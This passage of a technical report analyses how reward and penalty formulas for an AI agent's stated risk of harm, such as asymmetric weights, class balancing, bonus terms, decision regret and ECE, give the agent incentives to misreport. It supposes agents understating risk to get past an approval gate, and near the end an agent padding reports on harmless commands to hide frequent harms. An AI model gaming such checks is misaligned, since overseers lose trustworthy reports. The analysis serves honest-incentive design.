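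Unequal weights can also enter through a reward that looks much more elaborate. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained agents that use tools, having found that web search tends to make such agents more overconfident. They began with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on the agent's confidence. Under this reward, a correct answer given with no confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer given with no confidence. Xuan and colleagues wanted a clear margin between correct and wrong answers. One version shrinks the Brier penalty to a third, so that a correct answer always earns at least two thirds. Another, which they call the margin-separated calibration reward or MSCR, pays

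1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a correct answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one.

A correct answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.

Neither the margin nor the smaller Brier penalty changes which confidence is best, as long as stating a confidence doesn't change the answer. The two weights in MSCR can change it, because the best risk report multiplies the odds of being wrong by β₂/β₁ (own derivation). With equal weights, MSCR is the Brier reward plus constants, so it rewards honesty. But the definition requires only that both weights be positive, so a developer might tune them separately. Setting β₂ to three times β₁ to discourage false confidence would turn a 10% risk into a report of 25%. Setting β₁ to twice β₂ to encourage the agent would turn it into 5.3%. Keeping the weights equal and adjusting the margin instead avoids both distortions.

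Severity weights have the same effect. Suppose the developer multiplies the harm penalty by the hours of repair and leaves the no-harm penalty with a weight of 1. The agent's best report then multiplies the odds of harm by the average repair time in hours, so the agent doesn't need to know the actual time in advance. If a harmful migration takes 100 hours to repair on average, a believed risk of 10% becomes a report of 0.92, and a believed risk of 1% becomes a report of 0.50 (own calculation). A person who reads 0.50 can't tell whether harm is likely but minor or unlikely but severe. The developer can avoid this by asking for the probability and the size of the loss separately.

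A developer can safely give some migrations more weight than others, as long as the weight applies whether or not harm follows and the agent doesn't choose it. For example, counting migrations on a live database ten times as heavily as those on a test copy makes the agent's honesty matter more where the stakes are higher. But if the weight were the agent's own estimate of severity, the agent could shrink all its penalties by describing every migration as trivial.

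### Balancing rare and common outcomes

People who train classifiers often give rare cases extra weight, because a classifier can otherwise score well by ignoring them. The usual method gives each outcome half of the total weight. If a share b of migrations cause harm, each harmful case gets a weight of 0.5/b and each harmless one gets 0.5/(1 − b). Only the ratio of harmful to harmless weight, (1 − b)/b, matters.

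For a typical migration, the agent's believed risk equals the base rate, so the odds of harm are b/(1 − b). Multiplying by (1 − b)/b gives odds of 1, so the best report is 0.50, however rare harm is. If 10% of migrations cause harm, an agent that believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting 0.50. A believed risk of 1% becomes 0.08, and one of 30% becomes 0.79 (own calculation). The reports still rank the migrations correctly, but 0.50 now means "about as risky as usual", and a gate at 20% would block most ordinary work.

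Hathidara uses similar weights in a reward called balanced Brier, taking the base rate from each GRPO group of six attempts. Small groups reduce the distortion, because a group in which all six attempts succeed contains no failure to weight up. If an agent believes each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, the risk report that scores best under the balanced weights alone is about 0.32 with groups of six. It rises to 0.47 with groups of twenty and approaches 0.50 as the groups grow (own derivation).

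Balancing the training data has the same effect, but the formula doesn't show it. In Hathidara's recorded shopping data, the success rate was 7.2% before balancing and 35% afterwards. A plain Brier reward on the balanced data pushes the stated chance of success for a typical case towards 35%. That means a reported risk of 65%, when the original failure rate was about 93%. The direction depends on which outcome is rare. Balancing inflates the reported risk of rare harms and deflates the reported risk of failure on tasks that the agent usually fails.

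A developer can correct the reports by converting them back using the real base rate, b. For balanced weights, this means multiplying the reported odds by b/(1 − b), so when b is 0.10, a report of 0.50 becomes 0.10 again. The conversion needs an estimate of how often harm happens in actual use, which may differ from the rate in the training data. If balancing was only meant to show the agent enough examples of harm, a developer can instead select more harmful cases and give each one proportionally less weight, which restores the original proportions and keeps the Brier penalty proper.

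### Terms that depend on the report alone

Some formulas include a bonus or charge that depends on the report but not on what happened. Hathidara adds a bonus of 4c(1 − c) to the Brier reward, with a weight of 0.1, to keep the agent's confidence from collapsing to 0 or 100%. The bonus is largest at a confidence of one half and zero at both ends. It looks the same when written for risk, because 4r(1 − r) is symmetric. Subtracting it from the Brier penalty gives

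E(r) = (r − p)² + p(1 − p) − 0.4r(1 − r),

and the report that makes this smallest is

r = (p + 0.2) / 1.4 (own derivation).

The agent that believes its migration has a 10% risk of harm does best by reporting 0.21, which is enough for a 20% gate to block the migration. For a believed risk of 1%, the best report is 0.15. The best report is 0.14 for an action the agent considers perfectly safe and 0.86 for one it considers certain to cause harm. The formula therefore inflates risks below one half and deflates those above it, so it inflates almost every risk where harms are rare.

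The size of the distortion depends on the bonus's weight relative to the Brier term. Hathidara's default for training on recorded attempts weights the calibration term at only 0.3. If the Brier reward had that weight, the same bonus would turn a 1% risk into a report of 29% (own calculation). It is unclear whether the bonus distorts reports in practice. The agent that Hathidara trained live with this bonus had an average confidence of 16% over all steps, close to the 18% that the formula implies given that only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Over the first three steps of each attempt, however, its average confidence was 19%, about the same as the success rate and well below the 28% that the formula implies (own calculation).

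Code can undo the shift with p = 1.4r − 0.2, but as with weights, the conversion is correct only for an agent that has fully adapted. The log penalty is a better answer to the original worry because it deters false certainty without moving the best report. The plain Brier penalty also gives an agent no reason to report 0 unless it believes 0. If reports still collapse to the ends of the scale, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the training method or in a weak incentive at low risk, and the bonus only hides it.

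In a variant, Hathidara replaces the mid-scale bonus with one for reporting a confidence far from the group's average. The new bonus is 4(c − m)², capped at 1, where m is that average. It exaggerates differences: with a weight of 0.1, the best report is 1.67 times as far from the average as the agent's belief is (own derivation, treating the average as fixed). If the average risk report is 0.10, the best report is 0.27 for a belief of 0.20, 0.02 for a belief of 0.05, and 0 for any belief below 0.04. Every calibration reward that Hathidara used on the live agent contained one of these two bonuses, so those experiments don't show what a pure Brier reward would have done.

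More generally, suppose a developer starts with a strictly proper penalty and adds the same function of the report, g(r), whether or not harm occurs. The original expected penalty has zero slope at the honest report p, so the total slope there is g′(p). Unless that slope is zero, the agent can lower its expected penalty by reporting something other than its belief (own derivation). For example, if the developer discourages alarmism by adding just 0.1r to the Brier penalty, the best report is p − 0.05, with a floor of 0. The agent then reports the migration's 10% risk as 5%, and any risk of 5% or less as 0.

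Sahoo deliberately used such a term to imitate training that favours confident-sounding answers. It adds up to 0.5 to the reward for words like "certainly" and "definitely", whether or not the answer is correct. An agent rewarded only by that term would do best to sound certain about everything. A developer can create the same incentive by accident, for example by having a judge score reports for "decisiveness" and adding that score to the reward.

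### Hit-or-miss scoring

The crudest comparison checks only whether the prediction came true. A formula might treat any report of 0.5 or more as a prediction of harm, then give a penalty of 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. If harm has probability p, the expected penalty is p for every report below 0.5 and 1 − p for every other report.

Under hit-or-miss scoring, reports of 0, 0.10 and 0.49 for the 10% migration all have an expected penalty of 0.10. The formula is technically proper because the honest report is always among the best, but it rewards the agent only for naming the likelier outcome. It pushes the number neither up nor down, so the agent's other incentives determine which of the equally scored numbers it reports. If low reports get past the gate more often, an agent can report 0 for a 40% risk without increasing its expected penalty.

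A smooth curve can still reward misreporting. One of the rewards that Hathidara tested passes confidence through a steep S-shaped function to get a number g between 0 and 1. The reward is then g times the outcome plus 0.5 times (1 − g), as if the agent were dividing its stake between the outcome and a safe half point. The expected reward is 0.5 + g(q − 0.5), so the agent does best by reporting full confidence if q is above one half and zero confidence if it is below. This is worse than ordinary hit-or-miss scoring, where honest reports tie for best. Like the absolute gap, it rewards an agent for reporting a 10% risk as 0 (own derivation).

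Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, uses hit-or-miss scoring to reward agents that write database queries. The agent runs a query, looks at the result or error message, and then states whether it thinks its answer is right, using only yes or no. A right answer earns 1 point, and a statement that agrees with the eventual verdict on the answer earns a bonus of 0.1. The bonus applies only for the first two thirds of training. Although the agent makes this judgment after acting, the incentive is the same as for a forecast made beforehand, and the agent should say "wrong" only if it thinks an error is more likely than not.

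In tasks of up to six turns, ordinary reinforcement learning left a 7-billion-parameter model doubting itself too much, and 44.4% of the answers it called wrong were right. Zhu's bonus cut that to 7.7%, but the share of errors among answers the model called right only fell from 22.8% to 22.4%. In a separate test of a smaller model, at least 98.7% of its error flags were correct, but it caught only about 30% of its errors, compared with 26% without the bonus. The bonus therefore made the model far more reliable when it called an answer wrong, but not much more reliable when it called one right. The agent has no incentive to improve on this if the formula treats a 40% chance of error as "right".

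Zhu's main measure of success sets a different threshold for flagging. It gives 1 point for a right answer that the agent stands by, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.1 for any answer that the agent flags as wrong. An agent that maximized this score would flag an answer only if the risk of error were above 90%, whereas the training bonus makes flagging worthwhile above 50% (own derivation). Neither threshold would suit someone who wants a warning about a 10% risk. Zhu leaves numerical confidence to future work. The natural extension is to let the agent state a probability and replace the match bonus with a Brier reward. Squaring the error without letting the agent state a probability would not be enough, because the squared gap between two numbers that can only be 0 or 1 is the same as a hit-or-miss score.

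### Mismatch as a training weight

A mismatch between prediction and outcome can also affect training without being used as a reward. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a separate prompt to ask the model whether the attempt it has just made will succeed. The model can answer success, failure or uncertain. The attempt counts as a surprise if the model predicts success and fails, or predicts failure and succeeds. The training program multiplies the ordinary loss on a surprising attempt by 1 + α, where α is 1 by default, so the model learns more from it. The model gets no reward for a correct prediction.

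No penalty depends directly on what the model predicts, so the test for honesty has nothing to evaluate. The predictions can improve only indirectly, through the weights they share with the actions. The surprise measure should not be made a penalty as it stands, because "uncertain" never counts as a surprise and an agent minimizing this penalty would always give that answer. A small penalty for answering "uncertain" would fix this. If that penalty were 0.1, the agent would do best to predict success when it estimated the risk of failure at below 10%, failure when it estimated the risk at above 90%, and "uncertain" in between (own derivation).

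Zhang and colleagues compared their method, surprise weighting, with two simpler ways of increasing the weight on some attempts. One chose attempts at random, with the same total weight, and the other chose all the failures. Late in training on science questions, 34.2% of predicted successes turned out to be failures with the unmodified method, 33.3% with random weighting, 25.0% with failure weighting, and 20.9% with surprise weighting at its best setting, α = 0.5. Extra weight alone therefore made almost no difference, and most of the benefit came from concentrating on failures. At the default setting of α = 1, surprise weighting gave 23.9%, only about one point better than failure weighting.

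The case is weaker for tool-use tasks. Surprise weighting lowered the figure from the unmodified method's 40.7% to 33.6% at its best setting, but random weighting lowered it to 36.3%, more than half of that improvement. With α = 2, surprise weighting did worse than random weighting, at 38.2%. The accuracy gains also depend little on surprise. On science questions, average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7% with surprise weighting, at the setting with the fewest false predictions of success, and to 65.4% with random weighting.

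A further experiment, with a multi-turn conversational assistant, shows how a one-sided measure can mislead. Under GRPO with α = 2, only 2.5% of predicted successes were failures, compared with 5.3% for the unmodified method. But Zhang and colleagues report that the model had drifted towards predicting failure nearly every time. Its predictions were wrong in 16.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for the unmodified method and 12.2% with α = 1. A model that rarely predicts success has few chances to be overconfident, so someone who checked only for overconfidence would have picked α = 2, the setting that inflated risk most.

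The table lists the best report under each formula that works as a penalty or reward, and the result for a migration the agent believes has a 10% chance of harm (own derivations). "Odds" means the believed odds of harm, p/(1 − p).

| Formula | Best report | Direction of bias | Report at p = 0.10 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0 if p is below 0.5, 1 if above | Deflates risks below 0.5, inflates those above | 0 | Square the gap |
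| Report minus outcome | Always 0 | Deflates | 0 | Square the gap |
| Outcome minus report | Always 1 | Inflates | 1 | Square the gap |
| Reward proportional to confidence, +0.15 or −0.10 (Yuan and colleagues) | 0 if p is below 0.6, 1 if above | Deflates risks below 0.6, inflates those above | 0 | Use the squared version with the same stakes |
| Squared gap with weight w on underestimates | Odds multiplied by w | Inflates if w is above 1 | 0.25 for w = 3 | Weight both outcomes equally and lower the gate's threshold |
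| MSCR (Xuan and colleagues) | Odds multiplied by β₂/β₁ | Inflates if β₂ is larger, deflates if β₁ is | 0.25 for β₂ = 3β₁ | Set β₁ = β₂ |
| Squared gap with harm weighted by severity | Odds multiplied by average severity | Inflates if average severity is above 1 | 0.92 for a severity of 100 | Ask for probability and loss separately |
| Class-balanced squared gap, base rate b | Odds multiplied by (1 − b)/b | Inflates if harm is rare | 0.50 for b = 0.10 | Remove the weights, or convert back with the real base rate |
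| Brier with a mid-scale bonus of weight 0.1 (Hathidara) | (p + 0.2)/1.4 | Pulls towards 0.5 | 0.21 | Remove the bonus, or use the log penalty |
| Hit-or-miss (Zhu, for yes-or-no statements) | Anything on the same side of 0.5 as p | None, but no reason to be exact | Anything below 0.5 | Ask for a probability and use the Brier penalty |

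## Regret over the decision taken

All the formulas so far penalize the agent for the number it reported. A developer may care more about the resulting decision and penalize that instead, with one penalty for approving an action that proved harmful and another for blocking one that was safe. Such a formula can penalize missed harms more than false alarms without biasing the report, but only if the gate's threshold matches the penalties.

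### The break-even risk

Call the cost of a false approval A and the cost of a false block B, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An action with a believed risk of p then costs pA on average if it runs, and (1 − p)B if the gate blocks it. The two are equal when

p = B / (A + B).

This is the break-even risk. Running the action has a lower average loss than blocking it when the risk is below this threshold, and a higher one when the risk is above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the same threshold in terms of utilities.

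In the earlier example, the regret was 98 hours for running a harmful migration and 2 hours for reviewing a harmless one. The break-even risk is therefore 2/(98 + 2), or 2%, so the migration with a 10% risk should go to review. A gate set at 20% would let it run, with an average regret of 9.8 hours instead of 1.8 hours for review (own calculation).

### When decision regret is proper

Suppose the gate has a threshold t. If the report is below t, the action runs, so H(r) = A and N(r) = 0. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, so H(r) = 0 and N(r) = B.

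If t equals the break-even risk, an honest report always leads to the decision with the lower expected loss, so the formula is proper. Like hit-or-miss scoring, it isn't strictly proper, because every other report on the same side of the threshold does equally well. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the same point about the loss at any single threshold. With a threshold of 25%, an agent that believes the risk is 10% loses nothing by reporting 0.1% or 24%.

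If t differs from the break-even risk, the formula rewards misreporting for every belief between the two. When the gate's threshold is too high, an honest report in that range lets the action run although blocking would be cheaper, so the agent does best to inflate its report to t or more. When the threshold is too low, an honest report gets the action blocked although running it would be cheaper, so the agent does best to report something below t. Either way, it gains

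(A + B) × the distance between p and the break-even risk (own derivation).

The gain is therefore largest for beliefs close to the gate's threshold, where a small lie is enough to change the decision.

The misreport leads to the decision that has the lower cost under A and B, so it is harmless if those costs are right and nobody else reads the report. But the developer may have thought most about the threshold. If a safety team deliberately sets a strict threshold and someone else guesses the costs, an agent trained on those costs learns to get past the threshold by misreporting.

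The result extends to more than two options, such as running the migration, running it after a backup, or asking a person. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that if someone always takes the action that is best according to the report, the loss from that action is a proper penalty for the report. The agent's penalty and the choice of action have to use the same losses. If the agent, rather than a gate, decides whether to act, decision regret rewards good decisions but gives the agent no reason to report any particular number.

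### TeaParty's three-to-one weight

The software proxy described earlier comes from TeaParty, a small open-source project. The proxy's total regret counts each false approval three times and each false escalation once. *Human Proxy*, a page of the project's documentation, explains that false approvals count more because work the person would have rejected can spread before anyone notices, whereas an unnecessary question takes only a moment's attention.

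With these weights, the break-even risk is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25. The table shows what an agent trained on this regret would do best to report at different hypothetical gate thresholds (own calculation).

| Gate's threshold | Believed risk | Expected regret if honest | Best report | Expected regret of best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 (runs) | 0.50 or more | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 (blocked) | 0.25 or more | 0.70 |
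| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 (runs) | Below 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 (blocked) | Below 0.05 | 0.30 |

With the same costs, decision regret rewards an agent for overstating risk when the gate is at 0.50 and for understating it when the gate is at 0.05. A developer therefore can't tell from the costs alone which way decision regret pushes the report.

The threshold of TeaParty's real gate is close to the break-even risk. According to *Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, the proxy predicts what the person would say and escalates if its confidence is below 0.8. When it predicts approval, it therefore escalates if the risk is above 0.20. An agent trained on the three-to-one regret would gain by understating risks between 0.20 and 0.25, but TeaParty doesn't train its proxy this way. The weight of three only affects a running average that the developers use for monitoring.

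TeaParty's *Research Provenance* calls the approach "least-regret escalation" and explains that it uses a threshold on expected regret rather than minimax regret, which would choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Minimax regret would always escalate, however small the risk, because the worst-case regret is 1 for escalating and 3 for approving (own derivation).

The factor of three is a guess, so *Asymmetric Regret Calibration* also considers true ratios of 1.5 and 10, which give break-even risks of 0.40 and 0.09. The migration with a 10% risk should run if a false approval is less than nine times as bad as a false escalation, and should go to a person if it is worse than that (own calculation).

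The planned experiment would try weights from 1 to 10 and choose the one with the lowest total regret. But it calculates total regret with the weight under test, so a higher weight makes each false approval count for more. The developers expect a weight of 1 to give about 15% false approvals and 10% false escalations, a weight of 3 to give 3–5% and 25%, and a weight of 10 to give under 1% and 60%. If these are shares of all decisions, total regret per hundred decisions would be 25 for a weight of 1, between 34 and 40 for a weight of 3, and between 60 and 70 for a weight of 10 (own calculation). The experiment would therefore pick the lowest weight even if the results came out exactly as expected. A fair comparison would use the same estimate of how bad each type of error really is for every weight tested. A more basic problem is that changing the weight won't change any escalations if it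 affects only the monitoring average.

### Averaging over thresholds gives the Brier penalty

Decision regret can distinguish 0.1% from 24% if it is measured at many thresholds rather than one. Suppose a program draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 after the agent reports. It sets the penalty for a false block to t and for a false approval to 1 − t, so the break-even risk is t. The formula is then proper for every draw.

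If harm happens, the agent pays 1 − t whenever the threshold is above its report. If no harm happens, it pays t whenever the threshold is at or below its report. Averaging over all thresholds gives

H(r) = ∫ from r to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)²/2,

N(r) = ∫ from 0 to r of t dt = r²/2.

Averaged over the random threshold, decision regret is exactly half the Brier penalty, so it is strictly proper. A misreport changes the decision only if the threshold falls between the report and the belief. For example, if the agent believes 10% and reports 30%, the program has a 20% chance of drawing a threshold in between. The wrong decision then adds 0.10 to the penalty on average, so the misreport adds 0.02 to the expected penalty, which is half of (0.30 − 0.10)² (own calculation).

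The interpretation comes from Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the result with the factor of one half. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit this factor from their theorem, although the costs they define require it. The omission doesn't change which report is best.

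The costs have to change with the threshold. If a developer draws the gate's threshold at random but keeps TeaParty's costs of 3 and 1, the average penalties are the straight lines H(r) = 3(1 − r) and N(r) = r. The agent then does best to report 0 if it believes the risk is below 0.25 and 1 if it believes the risk is higher (own derivation). *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) finds the same contrast when the costs are also random. The average loss is the Brier score if the threshold matches the costs, and the absolute gap if the threshold is drawn without regard to them.

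A developer doesn't need to draw thresholds, because the Brier formula gives the average regret across them. The gate can stay at the real break-even risk while the Brier penalty scores the report, but the penalty needs an outcome, and the log often lacks one for blocked actions.

The thresholds can also be limited to part of the range. Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score for giving weight to thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible interval, such as 5% to 20%. This could also strengthen the Brier penalty's weak incentive at low risk. If thresholds range only from 0 to 0.05, an agent that believes 1% and reports 0.1% adds 0.0008 to its expected penalty, ten times as much as under the Brier penalty. The largest possible penalty is still slightly below 1. However, all reports of 5% or more get the same penalty, so the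 formula gives the agent no reason to distinguish 6% from 60% (own calculation).

### Penalties for answering instead of abstaining

Language models face a similar decision when they can either answer a question or admit that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a chance q of being right, the model expects to gain from answering if

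q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which is true exactly when q is above t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, the same ratio as TeaParty's, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this scheme. For each mathematics problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty. In preliminary experiments of up to 60 training steps, the model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold t. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and was still overconfident at t = 1, where only certainty would justify an answer.

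Wu and colleagues then asked the model to state its confidence with its answer, and had a program check whether that confidence was above the threshold. They also rescaled the points to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the break-even point at t. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence in either case. Xuan and colleagues started from the same reward. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produced a clipped log reward instead.

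Both versions worked much better. The table compares them with a model trained only to answer correctly, using 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

| Training reward | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.560 | 0.786 | 36.1% |
| Brier | 0.177 | 0.902 | 39.5% |
| Clipped log | 0.174 | 0.854 | 36.4% |

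With only 100 problems, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the training didn't make the model worse at mathematics. The improvement in calibration partly carried over to factual questions, which the model hadn't trained on. The Brier version's calibration error on these questions was 0.459, compared with 0.821 for the original model, but 0.459 is still large for a model that answered only 5.8% of them correctly.

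Wu and colleagues attribute the first scheme's failure to noise from random thresholds. This is plausible, because one sampled threshold gives the model much less information than the average over all of them. The training algorithm is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the first scheme and the successful log version both used GRPO. But the two schemes also differed in the scale of their penalties. In the first scheme, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points at t = 0.99, and its average over all thresholds is infinite, so a few extreme draws could have taught the model to refuse. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of sampling.

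Wu and colleagues would also have obtained a proper rule by averaging the original points without rescaling them. A correct answer with confidence c would earn c, and a wrong one would earn c + ln(1 − c). This is the Brier-log hybrid from earlier, apart from a constant, when written as a penalty on risk (own derivation).

### Where the asymmetry belongs

A missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm, as people who defend asymmetric penalties point out. But if the agent reports risk honestly and the gate is set at the break-even risk, the system's decisions already account for that difference.

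Weighting harm more heavily in both the report's score and the gate's threshold counts the asymmetry twice. Suppose a developer scores reports by the squared gap, with a weight of 3 on harm, and also sets the gate at TeaParty's break-even risk of 0.25. The agent that believes its migration has a 10% risk does best to report 0.25, so the gate blocks the migration. Blocking it has an expected regret of 0.90, compared with 0.30 for running it. The system needlessly blocks every action with a believed risk from 10% to 25% (own calculation).

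Separating the estimate from the costs also lets developers adjust a threshold when costs change without retraining the model, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues note. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) makes a similar argument about a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one. If prices or delays change, only the thresholds need recalculating, and people can still read and audit the model's estimate of its own success. Likewise, one honest report on a migration can be used with a 2% gate for a live database and a 25% gate for a test copy, whereas a report inflated to suit the live database would be wrong for the test copy.

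A better argument for some asymmetry in training is that a model can't learn to estimate every risk precisely, and errors near the gate's threshold do more damage than errors elsewhere. A developer might reasonably want training to concentrate on that region. Proper penalties allow this, because the weight can vary across thresholds as long as each threshold comes with matching losses. *Weighted Brier Score* uses such unequal weights. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues more generally that the right scoring rule for someone depends on the decisions they expect to face, so any proper rule could be the right one in some setting.

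### What inaccurate reports cost

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give an exact formula for the regret caused by miscalibrated reports. For all actions with the same reported risk, it compares that risk with the share that cause harm. If both lead to the same decision, miscalibration causes no regret. Otherwise, the average regret is (A + B) times the distance between that share and the break-even risk.

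*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which calibration error is harmless. A forecaster says 40% when the true frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the same choices as they would with perfect forecasts.

Agent B from the start of the report states a risk of 0.20 for small migrations, of which 2% cause harm, and 0.50 for large ones, of which 18% do. With TeaParty's costs, a gate at 0.25 correctly lets the small migrations run but blocks the large ones, although their true risk is below the break-even risk. The resulting regret is 4 × (0.25 − 0.18) = 0.28 per large migration, or 0.14 on average over all migrations. Raising the gate above 0.50 would remove this regret without changing the reports (own calculation). Perez-Lebel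 and colleagues prove that moving the threshold can always remove such regret if the true frequency of harm never falls as the reported risk rises.

Someone who doesn't know the costs in advance needs a more general guarantee. Hu and Wu bound how much a decision-maker could lose by trusting miscalibrated forecasts in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The worst-case average loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For Agent B, whose ECE is 0.25, the upper limit is 0.5, or 1.5 when rescaled to TeaParty's costs. This is about ten times the agent's actual regret of 0.14 (own calculation).

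Shaikh proves a bound based on the Brier penalty. In terms of the costs used here, decision regret is at most

(A + B) × √(excess Brier penalty),

where the excess is measured against the best possible estimate from the same evidence. For Agent B, this gives about 1.04, if the only evidence is whether each migration is small or large (own calculation). The bound holds only when the gate is at the break-even point. Shaikh retracted an earlier version that claimed it for any threshold, after finding a counterexample. In it, the break-even chance of success is 75%, but the model hands over only when its estimate is below 50%. If the true chance is 49% and the model estimates 51%, the error is only 2 percentage points, and the old bound would allow a regret of 0.02. The actual regret is 0.26, because the threshold is in the wrong place.

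When harms are rare and slow to repair, the bound is useful only if the agent is very accurate. In the example with a 2-hour review and a 100-hour repair, A + B is 100 hours. Sending every migration to review gives a regret of at most 2 hours per migration. The bound is lower than that only if the agent's average Brier penalty is within 0.0004 of the best possible (own calculation).

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good decisions at a particular threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time about an event that happens half the time. Its average Brier penalty is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying one half. But someone who has to bet whenever the probability is at least 10% earns 0.3 per round by trusting this forecaster and 0.4 by trusting the constant forecast. When the forecaster says 0, the event still happens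 20% of the time, so trusting it means skipping bets that should be made. A low excess Brier penalty is a more direct guarantee about decisions averaged over all thresholds, as *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) notes for statistical tests.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that, for any decision, acting on calibrated forecasts can't do much worse than acting on the base rate. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most four times the calibration error. But the base rate may be a poor standard. Agent A reports 0.10 for every migration and is perfectly calibrated. If a false block does 1 unit of harm and a false approval does 10, the break-even risk is 0.09, so the gate blocks everything. Small migrations have a true risk of only 2%, so blocking them does 0.78 units more expected harm per migration than running them (own calculation). Agent A gives the same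 number to cases with different risks, a problem Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss. Recalibrating the reports or moving the gate can't fix it. Agent A would have to distinguish small migrations from large ones.

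## Penalties computed over many outcomes, and running corrections

An agent that always reports the base rate, as Agent A does with 0.10, can also do very well on a penalty that a developer computes over a whole batch of actions. Developers may want to use batches because a single outcome is such weak evidence about a report. Some batch penalties even reward an agent for reporting the base rate when it knows the risk of every action.

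### Matching the average

The simplest batch penalty is the gap between the average report and the share of actions that caused harm. In the earlier example, 2 of 100 small migrations and 18 of 100 large ones caused harm. Agent A has a gap of zero, but so does an agent that swaps the two rates, reporting 0.18 for every small migration and 0.02 for every large one. The Brier penalty distinguishes them, averaging 0.084 for honest reports of 0.02 and 0.18, 0.090 for Agent A, and 0.109 for the swapped reports (own calculation).

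In a small batch, penalizing the absolute gap can reward an agent for misreporting even its average risk. Suppose an agent believes that each of ten migrations has an independent 5% chance of harm. There is about a 60% chance that none of them causes harm, so the agent minimizes its expected gap by reporting 0 for all ten (own calculation). Squaring the gap removes this incentive, but the penalty still doesn't distinguish Agent A from an honest agent.

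### Why ECE rewards misreporting

ECE compares reports with outcomes separately in each bin, which makes it look stricter, but an agent can choose which of its cases to pool because the bins depend on its reports.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which an honest forecaster who knows each case's true risk gets a far worse ECE than one who always says 0.5. Each true risk is drawn uniformly from between 1/3 and 2/3, so the honest forecaster almost never reports the same number twice. If ECE groups only identical reports, every group holds a single case, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The gap between the report and the observed frequency is therefore at least 1/3 in every group, and it averages 0.48. The forecaster who always says 0.5 puts all the cases into one group, where the observed frequency is close to one half.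 With 1,000 cases, this forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013 (own calculation of both averages).

Wider bins shrink the difference but don't reverse it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that when n cases are spread over m bins, honest forecasts have an error of the order of √(m/n), compared with √(1/n) for a constant forecast. Likewise, if the true risks of the migrations are 2% and 18% and an analyst uses ten equal-width bins, an honest agent has an expected ECE of 0.021 over 200 migrations, compared with 0.016 for Agent A (own calculation).

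The difference comes from chance. Even an honest agent's bins will contain slightly more or fewer harms than expected, and ECE counts every such deviation as an error. When all the cases share one bin, an excess of harm among small migrations can cancel a shortfall among large ones. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing every report in a batch with the average report never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

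An agent that sees outcomes along the way can do better still. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) use a sequence made of blocks of three events, which are a fair coin flip, an impossible event and a certain event. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and chance leaves the share of flips that come up 1 slightly off one half. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the flip. If the flip comes up 1, the forecaster says 0.5 for the impossible event too. If it comes up 0, the forecaster says 0.5 for the certain event instead. Exactly half of the events forecast at 0.5 then happen, so ECE is zero.

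An AI agent could use the same trick with routine commands. Suppose it has reported a 10% risk for each of ten migrations and two of them caused harm. If it then reports 10% for each of ten harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, it will have 2 harms in 20 reports, which matches 10% exactly (own calculation). The ten new reports would be false, and they would hide that the migrations were going wrong twice as often as the agent had said.

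### Truthful calibration measures

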